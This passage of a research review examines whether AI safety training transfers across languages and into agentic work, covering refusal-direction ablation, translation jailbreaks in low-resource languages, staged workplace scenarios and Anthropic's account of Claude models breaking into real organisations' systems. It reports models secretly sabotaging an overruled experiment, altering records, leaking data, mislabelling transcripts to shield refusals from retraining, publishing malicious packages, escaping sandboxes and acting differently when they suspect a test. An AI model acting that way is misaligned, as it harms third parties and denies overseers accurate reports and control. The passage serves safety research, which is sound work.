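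The intervention was a safety instruction. Every agent had the same weights and the same safety training from Meta, whether or not it received the instruction, so the result can't count as negative transfer of safety fine-tuning. At most, it shows that a safety instruction written in English can have a different effect on agents that speak Japanese.

Even this finding is uncertain, because each average comes from 15 runs and the 95% confidence interval for the Japanese effect extends from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui had not registered the comparison in advance and did not expect the reversal. In a later study with 10 runs per condition, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen3 model did not show the reversal, but that study is a weak test because the prompt did not reliably increase protective speech in either model.

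The index is a bigger problem. It adds the rate of private thoughts to the rate of sexual language and subtracts the rate of protective language, using keyword lists to detect sexual and protective language. An agent that objects to a sexual demand may raise the score by using words from the sexual list, and one that worries about the demand privately also raises it. When Fukui extended the work to 16 languages, private thoughts alone accounted for the difference between languages where the prompt lowered the index and those where it did not. Fukui also describes standardising the counts within each condition, which would make the average for every condition zero, so the published description must be incomplete or wrong.

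On other measures, the Japanese groups looked safer with the prompt. Agents used more protective language, and their refusals of an order to stay silent rose from 52% to 74%. But a later study found a refusal rate of only 38% with the prompt, so these rates are unstable too. Fukui argues that the protection was hollow because about 89% of it appealed to group harmony and confronted nobody. But this share was the same without the prompt, so it can't by itself explain why the prompt would make things worse.

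### Other cases of reduced safety

A convincing case of negative transfer would need to show that a model trained on safety examples is safer in the source domain, but less safe in the target domain, than the same model without that training. If safety doesn't improve in the source domain, the training has failed. The table lists five more candidates, four of which came up in the experiments on languages, speech and agents.

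| Training | Apparent harm | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen audio models, on spoken requests | Harmful compliance with typed requests up 17 and 25 points | Meets every condition |
| Qwen3 8B, in four languages | Harmful compliance in Javanese up 16 points | A second test showed a slight fall |
| Multilingual models, on refusals by o1-mini | Jailbreak success up by as much as 17 points | Ambiguous refusals in the training data |
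| Phi-4, on agentic tasks | Harm score up from 0.06 to 0.09 | Training also corrected heavy over-refusal |
| Four chat models, on multilingual refusals | Toxicity up 2 to 7 points in three of them | General instructions in the mixture may be the cause |

Neuwinger and colleagues' toxicity figures are new and describe the models after supervised training. DPO then brought toxicity in one of the three models below its starting level. Jagadeesh and colleagues found significant losses on three unnamed tests out of 53, which is too few to mean much. Tice and colleagues saw a small rise in bad choices, but after training that covered far more than safety.

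That leaves one clear case, the audio result, which comes from two related models in one experiment, and one unresolved case in Javanese. In both cases the twin had already had safety training, so the audio result shows only that new safety training can undo some of the effect of earlier safety training. None of the candidates shows a model that would have been safer with no safety training at all. However, few researchers who add safety data in one domain compare the model with a twin in other domains, so similar cases may have gone unnoticed.

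## Measurements inside the model: does one refusal signal serve every language?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may fulfil it in Swahili, either because it failed to recognise the harm or because it recognised the harm and still did not refuse. The answer doesn't show which happened, so researchers look at the model's internal activations.

### What the refusal direction is

Others had removed the refusal direction from the Llama models that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained on RefusEU. This direction is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. An activation is the list of thousands of numbers that a layer uses to represent a token. Each layer gives a different direction, so in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) kept the one that affected refusal most while changing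 other behaviour least.

They then changed the activations while the model was running. To remove the direction, they deleted the part of each activation that lies along it. To add it, they shifted the activations towards those of a harmful instruction. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, and its response described yoga as something that "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

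"The" refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although adding any of them had much the same effect. Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pushing a model along a harmfulness direction can make it judge a harmless instruction to be harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the two directions are almost unrelated in GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

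### One direction in 14 languages

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Most of the models they tested were fairly safe in most of these languages but not in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B, for example, complied with 0.4% of harmful requests in English, at most 7.9% in the other 12 languages, and 56.6% in Yoruba.

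Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts made every model much more compliant in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, leaving harmful compliance near or above 90%. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, cutting Gemma's to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

These results are good evidence that the languages share a refusal mechanism. They are weaker evidence that English safety training created it, because the tests used released models whose developers may have trained refusal in several languages.

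If all the languages share the mechanism, something else must explain why refusal is weaker in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But the model fulfilled 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so separation by this measure can't explain why it refuses more often in German.

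### Directions from poorly aligned languages

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026) tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table shows the model's compliance with harmful requests in each language after a refusal direction computed from English or one of the new languages is removed.

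| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik are misleading because the model already fulfilled most harmful requests in those languages. Ivanova therefore divides each increase by the largest possible increase. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir by 9.8 points out of a possible 12.1, which gives a score of 0.81. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir, which gives a score of −1.30.

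Transfer is therefore asymmetric. The English direction works in all four languages, and the Belarusian one works well in all but Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian, a score of 0.63.

Poorly aligned languages may give weak refusal directions because of how researchers compute the directions. In English, the model is about to refuse the harmful prompts, so the difference between the harmful and harmless averages captures refusal. In Bashkir, the model refuses only about one harmful request in eight, so the difference may mostly reflect subject and wording. Bashkir requests could then still trigger the common mechanism even if the Bashkir direction is useless. Adding the English direction cut harmful compliance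 from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This shows that the model can refuse in these languages, but not that it can tell which requests are harmful, because adding the direction pushes a model towards refusing anything.

Similarity between directions was also a poor guide to behaviour. At layer 30, which the experiment used, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were both nearly at right angles to the English one. Yet removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 33.2%, while removing the Bashkir direction barely changed it. The Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that is present at others.

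These findings come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident about the Bashkir.

### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, relied on geometry almost entirely. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a second version of each with local references. For each language, the researchers computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

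retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

Here r_en is the English refusal direction and r_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The retained component is 100% if r_ℓ is identical to r_en, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if r_ℓ points away from r_en.

For translated Swahili prompts in Llama, r_en · r_ℓ is 4.7303 and r_en · r_en is 17.3232, so the retained component is their ratio, 27.3%. A low value can mean that the other language's signal points in a different direction, is weaker, or both. Both are true here, since the cosine similarity is 0.46 and the Swahili difference is about 59% as long as the English one. Multiplying these gives 27% again.

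This was by far the highest value. For the other 11 model-language pairs in the main results, the retained component of translated prompts ranged from −7.4% to 8.6%, and six values were negative. Local references made little difference. In Llama, for example, the Swahili figure was 27.7% with them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the change of language rather than from unfamiliar cultural content.

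### What geometry can establish without scored answers

Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. They did not score the models' answers for compliance because they consider AI judges unreliable in these languages. The average probability was about 1%, from which they infer that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases.

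That inference is doubtful because a model can refuse in many other words. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* did score answers and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests and Qwen2.5 7B refused 22.9%. The prompts were different and the judge tended to overcount refusals, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

The refusal-phrase estimates don't match the geometry well either. Averaged over the models, the probability of a standard refusal was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, though Hausa retained almost none of the English signal. The probability was 0.2% in Swahili, which retained the most.

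The geometry shows that, at the layer reported, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts isn't the same in these languages as in English. It can't show how often a model refuses, or that requests in these languages fail to reach the English refusal mechanism. In Ivanova's experiment, the English direction controlled most of the remaining refusal in Bashkir even though the cosine similarity was about zero. Without a comparison model that had no safety training, the geometry also can't distinguish no transfer from weak positive transfer.

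Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend intervention experiments. They also warn that models split Amharic words into many fragments, which probably distorts the measurements.

### Training the parts that languages share

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for neurons that a model uses to refuse requests in several languages. They found neurons that contribute more to refusing harmful requests than to answering ordinary ones, then traced which of these affect one another or activate together from layer to layer. They call each language's network of linked neurons a safety pathway, and the part that overlaps with the English network a shared pathway.

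To test whether the shared pathways matter, the researchers replaced the activity of these neurons with its average on ordinary requests. In languages other than English, Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Replacing the activity of an equal number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7% when the shared pathways were replaced. Refusal in these languages therefore depends on parts of the model that it also uses in English. The test gives less evidence about how the models recognise harm, because the researchers chose the neurons for their contribution to refusals.

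They then trained only the neurons in the English pathway, less than 1% of each model's parameters. They trained one version on English safety examples alone and another on those examples plus translations. The table shows average harmful compliance across languages, including English, on AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

| Model | Safety examples | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None added | 3.8% | 12.3% |
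| | English only | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| | English and translations | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| | English only | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| | English and translations | 1.8% | 8.3% |

English-only training transferred well for Gemma. Its MultiJail rate in English was only 2.5% before training, so nearly all of the fall in the average must have come from the other languages.

Miao and colleagues' table probably swaps Qwen's starting compliance rates on AdvBench-x and MultiJail. As printed, it shows English-only training raising compliance on MultiJail by 8 points, which would be negative transfer. Elsewhere, though, they report starting rates of 14.4% on AdvBench-x and 28.1% on MultiJail for the same model, averaged over more languages. If the rates are swapped, English-only training cut the AdvBench-x rate from 15.2% to 5.9% and left the MultiJail rate almost unchanged, at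 22.8% before and 23.4% after, which would mean no transfer to MultiJail rather than negative transfer.

The method also helped in languages left out of training. When Miao and colleagues trained Gemma on every language but one and tested it on the omitted language, its MultiJail rate fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, averaged over five tests. The smallest improvement was in Afrikaans, where the rate was already low.

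With the same examples, the MultiJail rate was 24.5% after training all of Qwen's parameters and 8.3% after training only the safety pathway. This supports the fifth prediction, that the training method matters. In Llama, though, training an equally large set of random pathways lowered the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, while training the safety pathway lowered it to 5.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the examples rather than the choice of parameters.

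### Does the model recognise the harm?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which combines activations with scored answers. It covers 23 languages and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

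The researchers computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its activation lay along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in some languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. However, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the models usually refuse.

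The researchers then trained a small classifier on the activations, using high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the direction when the classifier classified a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This fits the fourth prediction, about the value of a little target data, although the researchers used the data to adjust an existing signal rather than to retrain the model.

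The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly classified as harmful but the model still did not refuse. In Gemma, 94% were requests that the classifier had missed. In Llama, the two causes were about equally common.

Reading harm from a model's activations does not prove that the model has recognised it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 ways of reading harm from 15 open models. Where a reading was independent of the model's decision to refuse, a classifier that used only a general-purpose summary of the text did just as well. The activations may therefore show what a request is about without showing that the model has judged it. The 23-language study adds to this concern because its harmless prompts derive from a collection of ordinary instructions,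 so a signal for alarming subjects would separate them from harmful requests almost as well as a signal for harm would.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) made a stricter comparison by pairing each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. In its middle layers, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Adding this direction throughout the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously fulfilled in Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Since they added the same direction for both kinds of request, the model must still have been distinguishing between them.

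Sarvam sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. The harm signal was only about 60% to 70% as strong in the Indian languages as in English, and strengthening it restored most refusals. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap "is not a detection failure", but these results suggest a weaker conclusion. Sarvam reasons mostly in English before it answers, so other models may behave differently.

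Models sometimes fail to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to state in English the goal of harmful requests. They succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. Yet the models gave harmful help less often in those languages (52.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% in English) because more of their replies were unusable. When they understood a request, they helped about as often as in English. Misunderstanding made these models less harmful, so it is a poor explanation for models that comply more in low-resource languages than in English.

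The most likely explanation for most of that extra compliance is that models detect the harm, but too weakly or in the wrong form to trigger a refusal. The evidence comes from open models with at most 30 billion parameters. How much of the compliance is due to weak detection, and how much to a failure to refuse after detecting the harm, clearly differs between models.

These measurements best support the first of the five predictions, that safety training helps when source and target share cues of harm, and helps less the further apart they are. The cue seems to be partly an internal representation shared across languages, and it is weaker in languages in which the model is less proficient. The second prediction, that safety training doesn't transfer where the model fails to detect the cues, needs adjusting because detection is a matter of degree. Safety training can fail to transfer to a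 language even when the model still detects some of the harm.

Measuring the same signals in an otherwise identical model without safety training would show what the training added. If that model already had a harm signal shared across languages, pretraining must have produced it, and safety training would only have had to connect it to refusal. Refusal could then fail in a low-resource language because that connection is weak, and training on a small number of refusals in the language might strengthen it. If the model had no shared harm signal, safety training would have had to create one as well, and a few examples would probably not be enough.

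## Evidence from released systems

Researchers can test a finished model with the same system prompt and tools that its users get, and its developer can also observe it in real work. These observations cover the strongest current models, on a far larger scale than the training experiments, many of which used small open models. Real use also provides reassurance that tests can't. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

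Studies of released systems can show a gap between two languages or tasks but not what caused it, because they lack an otherwise identical model without safety fine-tuning for comparison. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models for internal tests, but the comparisons below do not include them.

### Refusal across languages

In 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 just by translating English requests into other languages. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, this worked for 79% of requests in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones. Mixing several languages in one prompt worked up to 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and up to 40% on GPT-4. The review, which appeared in August 2026, concludes that safety remains much weaker in low-resource languages, but its rates for commercial models come from these older systems.

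Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more recent figures. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the seven languages.

| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
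| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.9% | Not available there |

A low average failure rate can conceal a high rate in one language. If each language had the same number of requests, all of Opus 5's failures could in principle be in Hindi, which would then have a failure rate of about 26%. That is unlikely, because *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports only minimal differences between the same seven languages. Even 26% would be far below 79%, although the two figures come from different tests. But all seven languages are better represented in training data than Hausa or Yoruba.

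Neuwinger and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on low-resource languages, from tests of open models in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled almost none of the translated harmful requests, while Olmo 3.1 fulfilled far more. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed a lot in widely spoken languages, and in some models it has narrowed in many other languages.

Translated requests do not cover every danger, however. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, despite its good record on translated requests, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A set of harmful requests written in English would not mention those products, and a speaker who asks about one may have no harmful intent that would give the model a reason to refuse.

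The system card also shows that a released product's safety depends on its instructions as well as its training. Fable 5.1 has the same weights in both columns of the table, so the fall from 5.3% to 0.5% must come from the instructions on Claude.ai. An outsider who tested only the website would overestimate the effect of the safety training.

Longer conversations may now be a bigger problem for these models than a change of language. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.9% of single harmful requests about child safety, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of longer conversations on the subject. The second test is harder, because a simulated user keeps pushing and one bad answer makes the whole conversation count as a failure. But Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which a test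 of single requests can't detect.

### Agents in staged scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. The table gives the rates for four scenarios. The first three had 20 runs per model, and the last had 90 calls per model.

| Setting | Behaviour counted | High rates | Low rates |
|---|---|---|---|
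| A research agent objects to an experiment on an AI model, and the team overrules it | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten models, 0 of 20 |
| A founder asks an agent on his laptop to tidy records that show a suspicious payment to himself | Altering records in a way that could hide evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20; Grok 4.3, 19 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0 of 20 |
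| An AI company's assistant finds that a published safety result may be false | Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 0 of 20 |
| A model must label whether another model obeyed instructions, knowing that the label will affect training | Giving the wrong label | Claude Mythos Preview, 86%; Claude Opus 4.7, 83% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing them on particular models, so a model with a low rate may just not have been tested on a version that would make it misbehave. The samples are also small, so a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

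The founder's scenario comes closest to a case in which refusal fails to transfer. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run, it removed the payment from a spreadsheet but later refused to falsify board meeting minutes. In another, it recognised the problem at the start and refused to send investors a misleading notice. So the model can refuse to help with this fraud, but does so unreliably when the fraud consists of ordinary office tasks.

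The labelling scenario points to a different problem, in which Claude models seem to have mislabelled transcripts to protect refusals they approved of. The transcripts showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The correct label was that it had disobeyed, but the prompt said this label would be used to train such refusals away. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

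If safety training taught the models this approval, it carried over to a task that called for accurate reporting. This would fit the third prediction, that transfer is negative where the cues are familiar but the right response differs. But without a twin that lacked safety training, nobody can tell whether that training was the cause. Models from other developers made far fewer of these errors, but Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that matter especially to Claude.

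### Claude models in real systems

Some failures have happened outside simulations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's machine. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that block hacking in released products were off.

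In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
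- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down. It went looking for the machine, decided that the internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine.

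Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when this could do harm. It considers both problems more severe than anything it had reported before, but not new. The models had no goals beyond the assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

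The evidence of bias is good. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called only about 1% of it real.

To test for recklessness, Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the output contained an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

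### Failed transfer or recklessness?

Opus 4.7's behaviour looks more like a failure of transfer than Mythos 5's does. When Anthropic interrupted replays to question it, Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real and that it had permission to attack. It acted against the company's site in 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% after Anthropic added a notice on the site denying access, and in none after a direct instruction from the operator. The model respected limits on its authority but needed to be explicitly reminded of them. This resembles the second prediction, in which a trained behaviour has no effect because the model does not recognise the cue for it.

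Mythos 5 is harder to explain this way because it sometimes recognised the cue and continued anyway. It also tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 59% of runs on simulated software and data tasks that were unrelated to hacking and that it could not complete within the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. Some of these models seem to be reckless in general, so a lack of safety examples about hacking can't be the whole cause.

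Task length also mattered. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This drop could be another failure of transfer, because safety training on short chats gives a model little practice in keeping to a limit over hundreds of its own actions. It could also be a general weakness in following instructions over long tasks.

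Training for other skills may also have contributed. Anthropic's models do much of their reinforcement learning in simulated environments, and the company suggests that this may incline them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act because the website or application was fake. They were fake, but the same habit does harm on the real internet. That would be negative transfer from skill training rather than from safety training. However, the habit became less common during training, and Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

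One comparison comes close to testing two models that differ only in their safety training. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with more exercises that reward appropriate restraint, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. More safety training of this kind therefore seems to transfer positively, and Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5.

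Failed transfer and recklessness probably both contributed, in different proportions in different models. The behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

### How often such failures happen

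Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no other incident as serious as these four. But when it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The search result mostly reflects how rarely a model gets both an impossible task and a way out to the internet. The simulation tests how models behave in that position, but it probably overstates the rate of harmful actions because another AI was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

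The rates found in everyday use are much lower. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, always to finish the user's task. But monitoring can miss things. When tested on the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

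### Models that suspect a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original staged scenario, but Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did so about 7% of the time after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. Some of its good behaviour in that scenario therefore depended on detecting the test.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's recreation of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only when they called the environment a simulation. The environment was in fact simulated, so the recreation can't show what the models would do if they believed the victims were real.

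In other cases the effect is unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to be meaningful. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, though it may still have suspected a test without saying so.

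This makes it harder to compare domains. If a model identifies staged agentic scenarios as tests more easily than it does harmful chat requests, the measured gap between chat and agents combines the effects of the new task and of test detection. The problem is also growing, since Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

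### Tests that resemble the training data

The hacking incidents could lead to the same problem as the blackmail test, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well after training on near copies. Anthropic has added impossible, misconfigured hacking exercises to its standard tests and is expanding its training on impossible tasks. A future model that does well on these tests may have learned to recognise that kind of exercise, and may be no more careful in other situations.

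The choice of test can make newer models look better than they are, even if they never trained on anything like it. Anthropic built its scenarios for biased reasoning from situations where Mythos 5 and other existing models had shown it. Later models may score better partly because nobody searched as hard for situations where they fail.

Language tests have a milder version of this problem. Most use requests translated from English, which may be much closer to a model's English safety examples than what a Hausa speaker would write. A small gap between English and Hausa on such a test could therefore underestimate the gap that Hausa speakers meet in practice.
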